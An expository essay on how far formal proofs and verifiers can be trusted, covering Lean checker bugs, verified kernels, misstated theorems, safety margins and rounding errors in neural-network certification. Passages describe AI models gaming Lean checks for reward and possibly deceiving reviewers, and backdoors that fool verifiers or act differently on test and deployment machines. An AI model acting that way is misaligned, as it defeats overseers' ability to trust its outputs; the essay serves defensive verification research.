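Let q be the probability that a checker accepts a particular invalid proof. Suppose that the checkers have separate authors and no code in common, so that for any given proof their mistakes are independent. The probability that both accept it is then q². Over all invalid proofs, the probability of a joint mistake is the average of q², and

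average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The variance is zero only if all invalid proofs are equally hard to recognise. Suppose instead that 1% of them are tricky, and that each checker accepts a tricky one with probability 1/100 and never accepts any other invalid proof. Each checker still accepts one invalid proof in 10,000 overall. But the probability that both accept the same one is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million, which is 100 times as high as before.

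Shared code or a shared misunderstanding makes a joint mistake more likely. If 10% of each checker's mistakes come from a flaw they share, the probability of a joint mistake is 0.00001 from the shared flaw plus 0.00009² from the rest.

| Relation between the two checkers | Both accept an invalid proof |
|---|---|
| Independent mistakes on equally difficult proofs | 1 in 100 million |
| Separate authors, with 1% of invalid proofs tricky | 1 in 1 million |
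| 10% of mistakes from a shared flaw | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All mistakes shared, as with an exact copy | 1 in 10,000 |

As with deliberate hardware faults, none of these figures applies to an adversary. Somebody who knows one flaw in each checker, and can combine them in a single proof as Kumar did, succeeds every time. If each checker independently has a 1/2 chance of containing a flaw that this person can find, and the flaws can be combined, the attack works with probability 1/4, however rarely the flaws affect ordinary proofs. An adversary can also make many attempts. An AI system that tried 100 million invalid proofs would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past both checkers, even if the two checkers were truly independent.

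Results from Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, suggest that real checkers tend to make the same mistakes. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one of these, and six of the nine accepted the same one. Some of the six are clearly related, such as nanoclo, written in Rust, and its Fortran version. But the overlap extends beyond related checkers. Nanoclo accepted two invalid proofs, and both were among the three accepted by lazylean, which is written in C++. If the mistakes were unrelated, the probability of this would be 3/97 × 2/96, or about one in 1,550. The nine checkers form 36 pairs, which gives several chances to find such a coincidence, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

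The arena's checkers are written in many languages, including COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. This variety protects against a bug in one language's compiler, but not against several programmers misunderstanding a rule of Lean's logic in the same way. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but this is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems, because some of the tests are past attacks on bugs that its developers have already fixed.

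Outside checkers also handle very large proofs poorly. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the current way of running outside checkers does not scale to projects of this size.

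### Verifying the checker

Another remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. Researchers used HOL Light, with one strong extra axiom, to verify both HOL Light's own logic and the code that implements it. Later work used CakeML, which belongs to the same language family as OCaml and has a precise mathematical definition and a verified compiler. Candle, a version of HOL Light built on CakeML, has a correctness proof that extends to the machine code.

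Lean has similar projects, such as Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a Lean checker written in Lean, with an unfinished proof that it follows the rules of Lean's logic. The checker also contained the Collatz bug, because its treatment of inductive types was a copy of the official kernel's. The proof did not yet cover that part, and de Moura thinks that trying to finish the proof would have exposed the bug.

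In October 2026 Lean began shipping with con-leche, a checker that comes with a finished proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. This means one can interpret all the accepted statements as true statements about sets. False has no such interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. De Moura reports that con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel when it checks Lean's main mathematical library.

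The theorem rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not in the compiler and runtime used to build and run it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a separate tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. To get past both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit faults in two unrelated compilers or runtimes, which de Moura considers very unlikely. This is a much better reason to expect independent failures than having two checkers written from the same description of Lean's logic, although hardware faults could still affect both con-leche and con-ron if they ran on the same machine.

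But Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and that kernel has had soundness bugs. Someone who doubts the kernel can ask for a verified kernel to check it, and then ask who verified that one. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) calls this problem an infinite regress of verifiers and collects versions of the objection going back decades, including one from Fetzer. He concludes that a proof never comes with a 100% guarantee, "only asymptotically increasing probability of correctness".

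The first half of that conclusion is right, for the same reason that no proof can certify a particular piece of hardware. The second half is too optimistic, because more checks bring the probability closer to 1 only if they can fail separately. A hundred checkers that implement Lean's logic with the same mistake are no better than one. It also doesn't help much if a checker accepts its own correctness proof, because, as Yampolskiy notes, an error in the checker could cause it to accept the proof.

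In practice, the regress is a smaller problem than it may seem. The con-leche theorem can be false only if its proof contains an error that the official kernel missed. An author is unlikely to write such a proof by accident, because the known bugs require carefully constructed input. That argument is weaker when an AI model wrote the proof, which is one reason to run it through other checkers. Of the arena's 36 checkers, 27 accept a large file exported from the con-leche project.

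### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it has a mechanical test for what counts as an axiom and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Lean's logic is such a system, so if it is consistent, nobody can prove in Lean, without further assumptions, that Lean's rules cannot lead to False. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that no checker can ever be verified, but it is about whether a formal system can prove its own consistency.

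Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

Gödel's theorem still allows several useful kinds of proof. People can prove in Lean that a certain program follows Lean's rules exactly. That claim is about the program, so it can be true whether or not the rules are consistent. People can also prove one system consistent in a stronger one, which is why the proof of HOL Light in HOL Light needed an extra axiom. And they can prove conditional guarantees. Con-leche's theorem assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, so proving the theorem in Lean doesn't contradict Gödel's.

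That assumption remains in the trusted base, but Hales describes a result by Benjamin Werner that makes it easier to accept. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory closely related to Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. Mathematicians have used set theory for more than a century without finding a contradiction, which is evidence that it is consistent but not a proof.

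In 2014, Hales gave the usual warnings about flipped bits and idealised models of computers, and added that a proof in HOL that HOL is correct has "the evident dangers of self-justification". He thought these dangers minimal once other proof assistants had checked a translation of the proof. He still considered formal proofs orders of magnitude more reliable than papers checked by human referees. He was comparing two ways of catching honest mistakes, at a time when no AI system was trying to fool the checker.

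### A bet on false proofs

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether an AI-written false proof would also get past human experts. One has a background in applied security, and the other writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. The security specialist wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to discover, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on the proof and discuss it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement of the theorem.

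Both expect AI systems to find more soundness bugs and to exploit them. They disagree about how well the cheating can be hidden.

The security specialist's argument starts with reinforcement learning, in which companies reward an AI model whenever its output passes some test. Lean is attractive for this because it tests proofs automatically, but models trained this way have often learned to cheat. If a company also uses reviewers to catch cheating during training, a model may learn to deceive them too. The specialist thinks OpenAI's models may have found some of their Lean bugs while trying to earn a reward, rather than because somebody had asked them to look. An attack could also spread over many places that each look harmless, or exploit physical weaknesses in memory chips.

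The Lean programmer thinks such tricks are fragile, because experts can examine a suspicious proof in many ways and a trick has to survive all of them. For instance, the invalid definition in the Collatz "disproof" causes an error before it reaches the kernel if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. Programs that change how Lean reads a file have to use conspicuous commands, which a text search can often find. Experts can also load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and study it without running any of the author's code. The Lean programmer worries most about volume, since a small trick could be hard to find in 100 million lines.

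The Collatz case offers some support to each of them. Gopinathan's diagnosis came three days after publication, which is more than 48 hours. But people who reviewed the proof could tell that it was cheating, and a sudden solution to a famous problem makes people suspicious.

The terms of the bet leave out what may be the more dangerous case, a false proof of a dull technical lemma deep inside the verification of some product. Such a proof might never attract the attention of two experts, so it could go unnoticed for years and the Lean programmer would still win the bet.

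### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a flawless checker does not protect against a misstated theorem. In an experiment described in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstatement used Lean's rule that subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 = 0.

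The correct condition for an even number n is that there are primes p and q with p + q = n. It may seem equivalent to require that

(p + q) − n = 0.

For integers it is, but with Lean's subtraction, the second condition holds whenever p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 so satisfy it for every even number from 6 up. Karazoupis submitted a short proof of the misstated conjecture, and all six kernels in an online version of Comparator accepted it.

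They were right to accept the proof, which is valid but does not prove Goldbach's conjecture. Kumar's "disproof" had the intended statement but an invalid proof, which a better kernel would reject. A better kernel makes no difference here, so somebody has to read the statement or test it. Trying n = 20 is enough to reveal the problem, since 3 + 3 is not 20. When Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, the two primes had the right sum for only one of them.

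A mistake of this kind is easy to find in one line but much harder in a large project written by AI. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, explains that Lean code is an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs tests before anyone relies on it. By mid-November nobody had systematically run those tests on OpenAI's release.

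Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The formal proof, written in Lean, still establishes the theorem it states. But it cannot show that the written argument is correct, because an AI system that translates an argument may repair or replace parts of it to satisfy the checker.

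Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case, though people can often settle what a particular sentence means. A guarantee about a machine depends little on whether the formal proof follows a written argument, as long as the formal statement expresses what the engineers need.

A statement may depend on many definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning, so checking it can involve much more than reading one line. Lean's mathematical library contains over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales. The two people who made the bet both recommend treating every new definition as suspiciously as mathematicians usually treat a new axiom.

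## Proofs with a safety margin

A valid proof of the right statement can still rest on assumptions that are only approximately true. Sensors read slightly high or low, processors round their results, and motors wear out. Engineers can allow for such errors by proving more than they need. Suppose a quantity must stay below 10, and they prove that it stays below 5 in their model. If the model's errors add less than 5, it is exactly true that the real quantity stays below 10, even though the model is only approximate.

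The surplus is the proof's margin. It lets the proof assume only that the model's error is smaller than a stated amount, rather than that the model is exactly right. People can sometimes prove this weaker assumption too, and when they can't, it is at least easier to test.

### A controller with room to spare

Suppose a controller keeps the temperature of a tank near a target. Let x be the deviation from the target in degrees. At each step the controller removes a tenth of the deviation, and a disturbance w, such as a draught, changes the temperature a little:

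x(next) = 0.9x + w.

The specification is that the deviation never exceeds 10 degrees in either direction. Assume that |w| never exceeds 0.5 and that the deviation starts within 5. After one step it is at most

0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5.

A deviation within 5 is therefore still within 5 after the next step, and by induction it stays there forever.

The specification allows a deviation of 10, so the disturbances can be larger than assumed without violating it. Since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, the deviation stays within 10 as long as |w| never exceeds 1, which is twice the assumed limit. The guarantee fails for larger disturbances, since a disturbance of 1.1 in the same direction at every step takes the deviation from 5 to more than 10 in 18 steps.

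The margin also covers errors unrelated to draughts. Suppose the real controller is weaker than the model and leaves 95% of the deviation instead of 90%. Since 0.95x = 0.9x + 0.05x, engineers can count the extra 0.05x as part of the disturbance. It is at most 0.5 while the deviation is within 10, and the draughts add at most another 0.5, so the total is at most 1 and the specification still holds. But this uses up the whole margin. If the draughts reached 0.6, the deviation could exceed 10, although the modelled controller would have kept it within 10.

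A single disturbance can be much larger than 1 without taking the deviation past 10. If the deviation is 5 and a disturbance of 5.5 arrives, the deviation becomes exactly 10. With ordinary disturbances afterwards, it is at most 9.5 after one step and at most about 6.7 after ten, so most of the margin is available again. The system recovers because the controller shrinks the deviation at every step. Without the controller, x(next) = x + w, and disturbances of 0.5 in the same direction would take the deviation from 5 past 10 in eleven steps.

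### Sets that a system never leaves

The interval from −5 to 5 is an invariant set, meaning that once the system is inside it, no allowed disturbance can take it out. We can prove a system safe by finding an invariant set that contains every possible starting state and no forbidden state. To show that a set is invariant, we only need to check that no single step from a state inside it can lead outside. It follows by induction that no sequence of steps can.

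Some invariant sets leave more room for error than others. The interval from −c to c is invariant for disturbances up to 0.1c. For c = 5 this bound is 0.5, exactly the assumed limit, so a disturbance of 0.500001 could push the deviation past 5. For c = 10 the bound is 1, twice the assumed limit. Engineers who only need the deviation to stay within 10 should therefore also prove that the larger interval is invariant, even though the claim about the smaller one sounds stronger.

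Systems with many variables can have invariant sets with complicated shapes, which people often describe with a function called a barrier certificate. This function B is at most 0 in every starting state and greater than 0 in every forbidden state, and no allowed step can raise it from at most 0 to above 0. The system can therefore never reach a forbidden state. For the controller, B(x) = |x| − 10 works. If B(x) is at most 0, the deviation is at most 9.5 after the next step, so B is at most −0.5 and the proof still holds if each step has an extra error of at most 0.5.

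For a system that moves continuously, it is enough to show that B is decreasing whenever it equals 0. Omohundro's argument about the weight on a spring was similar, since the states with no more than the starting energy form an invariant set. But an ideal spring without friction has no margin, because small, well-timed pushes can add energy without limit. Friction provides the margin by removing energy, much as the controller removes a tenth of the deviation.

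### Rounding error

Rounding suits this kind of proof because we can bound its error in advance. Most computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits: 53 in the 64-bit format and 24 in the 32-bit format. If the result is neither too large nor extremely close to zero, a basic operation such as addition returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. For 64-bit numbers u is 2^−53, or about 10^−16, and for 32-bit numbers it is 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8.

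The errors of many operations add up, and the order of the operations affects the result. *DTX* (2026), which describes a chip for training AI systems, gives the standard bounds for adding K numbers x₁, …, x_K. If the machine adds them one after another, the error is at most about

(K − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |x_K|).

Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, shrinks the factor K − 1 to log₂ K, rounded up. For 1,024 numbers, this reduces the bound from 1,023 units to 10. Both bounds depend on the numbers' absolute values, so when large positive and negative numbers cancel, the error can be far larger than the correct sum.

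Engineers often cannot choose the order in which numbers are added. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that on GPUs this order depends partly on the hardware and partly on the software. Some programs add partial results in an order that depends on how the GPU schedules its work, so the same calculation can give slightly different answers when repeated on the same machine.

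One response is to make the results bit-for-bit identical, as *CertiSum* (2026) does for training across different hardware and different ways of dividing the work. But identical results can still share a rounding error. *DTX* instead recommends comparing the chip's output with a more precise calculation and accepting any difference within a proved bound. *DTX* says that tolerance "is not a retreat from rigor", which is right as long as someone has derived the tolerance rather than picked a number that makes the tests pass.

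### From a wave equation to a C program

Programs that simulate physical systems make another kind of error, because they replace continuous motion with a finite number of steps. Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting Computations*, bounded both errors for a short C program that simulates a vibrating string. The string's displacement p at position x and time t obeys

∂²p/∂t² = c² · ∂²p/∂x²,

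where c is the speed of the waves. The program divides the string into intervals of length Δx and time into steps of length Δt. It computes each new displacement from the two previous displacements at the same point and the current displacements of the two neighbouring points.

The method error is the difference between the string's exact motion and what the program would compute without rounding. Boldo and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently small steps, this error is at most a constant times (Δx² + Δt²). Their proof requires the exact motion to be smooth enough and a wave to travel less than one interval in each time step.

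The rounding error was harder to bound usefully. They scaled the problem so that the exact displacement never exceeds 1, and found that computing a single new value adds an error of at most 78 · 2^−52. A simple analysis then assumes the worst at every step and gives a bound that doubles each time, so it is useless after a few dozen steps. But many of the errors cancel. Boldo and colleagues showed that the errors made l steps ago affect a present value with weights that add up to l + 1. After k steps, the rounding error is therefore at most

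78 · 2^−52 · (1 + 2 + … + (k + 1)) = 78 · 2^−53 · (k + 1)(k + 2).

After 1,000 steps this is less than 10^−8.

The total error, measured as a kind of average along the string, is at most

C₁(Δx² + Δt²) + C₂/Δt²,

for constants C₁ and C₂ that the proof provides. Smaller steps reduce the first term but increase the second, because the program needs more steps and so rounds more often. For a string of length 1 simulated for one unit of time, C₂ is about 3.7 × 10^−14. Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is simply Δt². The bound is then smallest when Δt is about 0.0004, where it is roughly 4 × 10^−7, and no choice of step size can improve on that.

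With such a bound, an engineer can draw a definite conclusion from an approximate calculation. If the string's average displacement must stay below 0.5 and the total error is at most 0.01, any computed average below 0.49 is good enough. Because the actual error may be far smaller than 0.01, the engineer may reject some acceptable designs, but will never approve an unacceptable one.

Coq checked all of this except a lemma that the weights are never negative, which was proved only on paper because it needs difficult results about special polynomials. The program has a few tens of lines, while the proof has more than 16,000 and took several months of work. The proof starts from the wave equation, so it does not cover whether a real string obeys that equation.

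### The score gap of a classifier

The same reasoning applies to neural networks that classify images. Such a network computes a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A change to the image too small for people to notice can sometimes change the answer. Researchers therefore try to prove that an answer is robust, meaning that it stays the same for every input within some distance r of the original.

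Let m be the gap between the winning score and another class's score. Suppose that changing the input by a distance d changes this gap by at most L · d in exact arithmetic, so that L measures the network's sensitivity. Suppose also that rounding changes the gap by at most e. After any input change of at most r, the exact gap is at least m − Lr, and the gap that the deployed network computes is at least

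m − Lr − e.

If m > Lr + e, this is positive, so the other class cannot win. If the inequality holds for every other class, the deployed network gives the same answer for every input within r.

If L = 2, r = 0.3 and e = 0.05, then Lr + e = 0.65, so a gap of 0.7 is enough. A gap of 0.62 would be enough in exact arithmetic, because it is greater than Lr = 0.6, but the deployed network might give a different answer for a nearby input.

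If m comes from the deployed network itself, rounding may have affected the gap for the original input as well as the gap for the changed one, so e has to cover both errors. Murray (2026) proves a theorem of this form, with two separate rounding terms, in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

Choosing a larger L cannot account for the rounding, because no finite L is large enough. If a machine rounds to whole numbers, the inputs 0.4999 and 0.5001 become 0 and 1, so the output changes 5,000 times as much as the input. This ratio grows without limit as the inputs on either side of 0.5 get closer together. The rounding error therefore needs its own term that does not shrink with r.

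To find e, Murray works through the network one layer at a time. If D is the bound on the error that enters a layer, the bound on the error that leaves it is

D(next) = αD + β,

where β covers the layer's own rounding and α is the most that the layer can magnify an earlier error. This has the same form as the equation for the tank. But α can be greater than 1 in a neural network, and the error bound then grows from layer to layer instead of settling down.

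### Verifiers that ignored rounding

Many verifiers for neural networks leave out e. They analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, and some do their own calculations in floating point without bounding the errors. *TorchLean* (2026), which models neural networks in Lean, warns that people can then prove a property of a different network from the one the deployed system runs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for wrong certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. A complete verifier is supposed either to prove an answer robust or to find a counterexample, so it certifies inputs right up to the point where robustness fails. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then looked for an allowed change that made the scores almost equal, and added tiny random changes until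 rounding changed the answer.

They tested five implementations of the network's arithmetic on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network classified differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. The other 238 cases are weak evidence that the certificates were correct, since the search sometimes failed because the verifier ran out of time.

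CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened versions. It overestimates how much the scores can change, which gave it an accidental safety margin. But nobody had compared this margin with the rounding error, and when Jia and Rinard designed a network to make CROWN fail, it also gave a false certificate.

They also considered the obvious remedy of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. This guarantees nothing unless somebody has proved that the verifier's error is smaller than the difference between the two radii.

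Another of their suggestions can remove the rounding error completely. Suppose the network's numbers are restricted so that every correct sum is a multiple of 0.25, and the computed sum is never wrong by more than 0.1. If the computer gets 3.31, the correct sum must be 3.25, because every other multiple is more than 0.1 away. Rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact value before the error can grow. Digital circuits work on the same principle, since a gate treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1.

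*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi et al., 2021) showed that rounding can change even decisions that are not close. For some inputs, one neuron in the paper's network adds a huge number ω, −ω, and 1. The correct sum is 1. But if ω is 2^54, the 64-bit format rounds ω + 1 to ω, and subtracting ω leaves 0. The network added the 1 last and got 1, while the verifier's software added it earlier and got 0. The neuron works as a switch that is on in the real network but off in the verifier's calculations.

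They used it to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. Whenever the top left pixel was brighter than a certain level, the network moved its answer up by one digit. Anyone could trigger this with a small change to any image, so the true error rate under attack was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

A verifier that included a proper rounding bound in e would not have certified the network. For the three numbers ω, −ω and 1, the bound for adding them one after another is about 8, much larger than the correct sum. Zombori and colleagues proposed a defence that takes less computation, changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This hardly affects ordinary networks, but ω and −ω no longer cancel. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. In a test where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected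 it for 98.3% of the images. They offered this as a defence against their own attack and expected that other numerical attacks were possible.

This attack does not work on the verifiers that bound their own rounding errors. In 2025 researchers defeated these too, by exploiting the difference between the exact network that the verifiers analyse and the one that runs. Murray describes their backdoors as triggered by the environment in which the network runs, such as the order of its additions or the precision of its arithmetic, rather than by an input. A network could therefore behave well on the machine where people test it and badly on the one where they use it. The researchers knew of no sound verifier that was immune to these backdoors.

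People often test and deploy on different machines. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) notes that most verification is done on computers such as servers, even for networks that will run on small embedded devices. The paper calls the known remedies far too inefficient for practical use.

### A check that counts the rounding

Murray, who had earlier written with van Oorschot about the side effects of proofs, tested a certifier that should have been harder to fool. It uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own, and it comes with a formal proof of correctness. It also overestimates L, and Murray wanted to know whether the overestimate is large enough to make up for the network's rounding errors, which the proof does not cover.

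Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks with 32-bit arithmetic, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, which are far too small to matter. A search of the test images found none at the distances researchers normally use. The margin was large enough in practice, though nobody had checked it against the rounding error.

Murray then deliberately enlarged the rounding errors in a network for handwritten digits by adding a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors about a million times as large as before. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% originally, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. At least 24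 of these certificates were false at the normal distance. Similar changes to networks for images of clothing and for colour photographs produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively.

Murray's own certifier subtracts a proved bound on the rounding error from the score gap. It rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it certified nothing at the normal distances for the altered networks. For ordinary networks, the extra caution usually costs little:

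| Test inputs | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, counting rounding | Certified, counting rounding with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST-ByClass) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

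The photographs lose the most because their inputs, relative to the allowed change, are about six times as large as those of the letters and digits. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in a calculation, while Lr depends only on how far the input may change. The network's size doesn't explain the difference, since the network for letters and digits has the same architecture.

The last column combines a measurement with a proof. Before deployment, one can run the network on the same input in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and measure the difference between the results. The 64-bit result also has an error, but its proved bound is tiny. Adding this bound to the measured difference gives a proved limit on the 32-bit error for that input. Nobody can measure every nearby input, so the method uses measurements from the original input to tighten a bound that covers them all.

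By contrast, *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking outsourced neural-network calculations, combines proved bounds with thresholds based on the typical size of errors in experiments. These thresholds are tighter than the proved bounds and work with existing software, but they are not proved, so the error in an honestly performed calculation could exceed them on an unusual input.

Murray's certifier takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop, so not every method that accounts for rounding is inefficient. But it handles only fairly simple networks. With 64-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding doesn't reduce the number of inputs certified, but with 16-bit arithmetic the error bounds are so large that the certifier certifies none. The theory also leaves out some shortcuts that AI chips use to speed up their arithmetic. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified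 Python program.

### What a margin cannot absorb

A margin helps only against errors smaller than the margin. Suppose a particle flips a bit in the tank controller's memory, with the same effect as adding 64 to w. If the deviation was within 5, it is now between 59 and 69, and it can take up to 25 more steps to get back within 10. A flipped bit worth 1, 2 or 4 would have been harmless, because the deviation would have reached at most 9. But a bit worth 8 could take it to 13, past the limit of 10. To tolerate all of these flips, the engineers would have to raise the limit to at least 69, which would make the specification useless. Error-correcting memory or a vote among several computers is a better defence against them.

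A program's choices can also turn a small error into a large one. For example, if a program clears an aircraft to land when the previous one is at least a distance d away, an error of one metre can reverse the decision when the actual distance is close to d. A program that returns the larger of two numbers does not have this problem. If an error of at most e makes it pick the wrong number, the two numbers were within e of each other, so the result is at most e too small.

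Whether a margin helps depends on the specification. If the program must never give clearance when the distance is less than d, it can wait until the measured distance is at least d plus the largest possible measurement error. It will then sometimes delay a landing that would have been safe. But if the program must give clearance if and only if the distance is at least d, no margin is enough, because the true distance can be so close to d that the measurement does not determine whether it is at least d.

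Classifiers have the same problem. Jia and Rinard consider a network whose scores vary continuously. They prove that if it robustly assigns some input to a given class, but does not assign every input to that class, then there are inputs whose worst-case score gap is positive but arbitrarily small. So some inputs will have a gap too small to certify, however accurate the arithmetic. A system that uses such a classifier needs a safe response for these inputs, such as asking a person.

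A margin does not help if the specification is wrong. If the contents of the tank spoil at a deviation of 4 degrees, a proof that the deviation stays within 5 does not show that they are safe, even though 5 is well below the specified limit of 10. A classifier can also be robust and wrong, because robustness only means that its answer does not change. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. In Murray's results for particle collisions, counting rounding but not measurements, the certifier certified 76.76% of the test inputs, but only 59.13% were both certified and correctly classified, so nearly 18% of the inputs had wrong answers that were certified as robust.

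Finally, something can happen that the model does not allow for. If the tank's controller loses power, the deviation no longer shrinks by a tenth at each step, and ordinary disturbances can push it past the limit in eleven steps. The engineers could widen the model, as a sound overapproximation requires, although researchers disagree about how far this is possible for an AI agent's surroundings. Widening the model also weakens what the engineers can prove. If they allow disturbances of up to 100 degrees, they can prove only that the deviation stays within 1,000 degrees.

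## Putting a number on the doubt that remains

Engineers who have proved that a system fails at most once in a billion uses still have to decide how much to trust the proof. A margin covers only errors smaller than the margin, and two checkers can miss the same mistake. The engineers want to know the probability that the system will fail, but their proof limits that probability only on the assumption that their argument is sound.

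### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to get from one probability to the other. They were writing about scientific reports on possible catastrophes, but their reasoning applies to any argument for a low risk. Every failure happens either when the argument is sound or when it is not, so

P(failure) = P(failure and sound) + P(failure and unsound).

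The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) · P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) · P(unsound),

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is".

Suppose the proved failure rate is 10^−9 per use, the argument has a 10^−4 chance of being flawed, and the system fails with probability 10^−2 if it is. The total is

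10^−9 × 0.9999 + 10^−2 × 10^−4 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6.

This is about a thousand times the proved rate, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Improving the proved rate from 10^−9 to 10^−12 would lower the total by only 0.1%, while halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it. Even a proof that rules out failure completely would leave the 10^−6 probability that comes from the possible flaw.

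When an argument claims a failure rate as low as 10^−9, almost any alternative is higher, as Ord and colleagues point out, so an unknown flaw is unlikely to mean that the system is safer than claimed. When the claimed rate is moderate, correcting for a possible flaw hardly matters, since it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%.

Their main example is the RHIC particle collider in the United States. Before it began running, physicists considered whether it could turn the Earth into a hypothetical substance called strange matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10^−9 per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 10^−4 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk estimate.

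The safety case did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such disasters are rare, but if one had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below 10^−12 per year, so the reassuring conclusion still held. The factor P(failure | unsound) accounts for cases like this, where a flawed argument has a true conclusion.

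Ord and colleagues consider an argument sound if its background theory and model are both adequate for the purpose and its calculations are correct. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A proof checker helps only with the calculations. If each of the three requirements has a 0.1% chance of not being met, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being unsound, and an infallible checker would reduce this only to about 0.2%.

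### Software that may be perfect

A second safeguard can help when the argument for the first is wrong. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it has no faults, so its designers had to show only that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

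As with two proof checkers, the failure rates of the two systems can't simply be multiplied, because some situations are hard for both. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids this problem by replacing the simpler system's failure rate with the probability that the system is not perfect. Software is perfect in this sense if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. Assessors can estimate this probability even though nobody can be certain that a system is perfect.

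This is the probability that a device is imperfect, not the rate at which it fails. A device with a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect has at least a 99.9% chance of never failing, whereas a device that fails on one demand in 1,000 will almost certainly fail at some point during 10,000 demands.

Let a be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and b the probability that the simple system is imperfect. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if both systems fail, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

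P(both fail) ≤ P(complex system fails and simple system is imperfect) = a · b.

The inequality already assumes that the simple system, if imperfect, fails whenever the complex one does, so difficult situations cannot make the result any worse. The multiplication is justified because the simple system is either perfect or not, and this does not change from one demand to the next. Assessors who know a and b learn nothing more about whether the simple system is perfect when the complex one fails on a demand.

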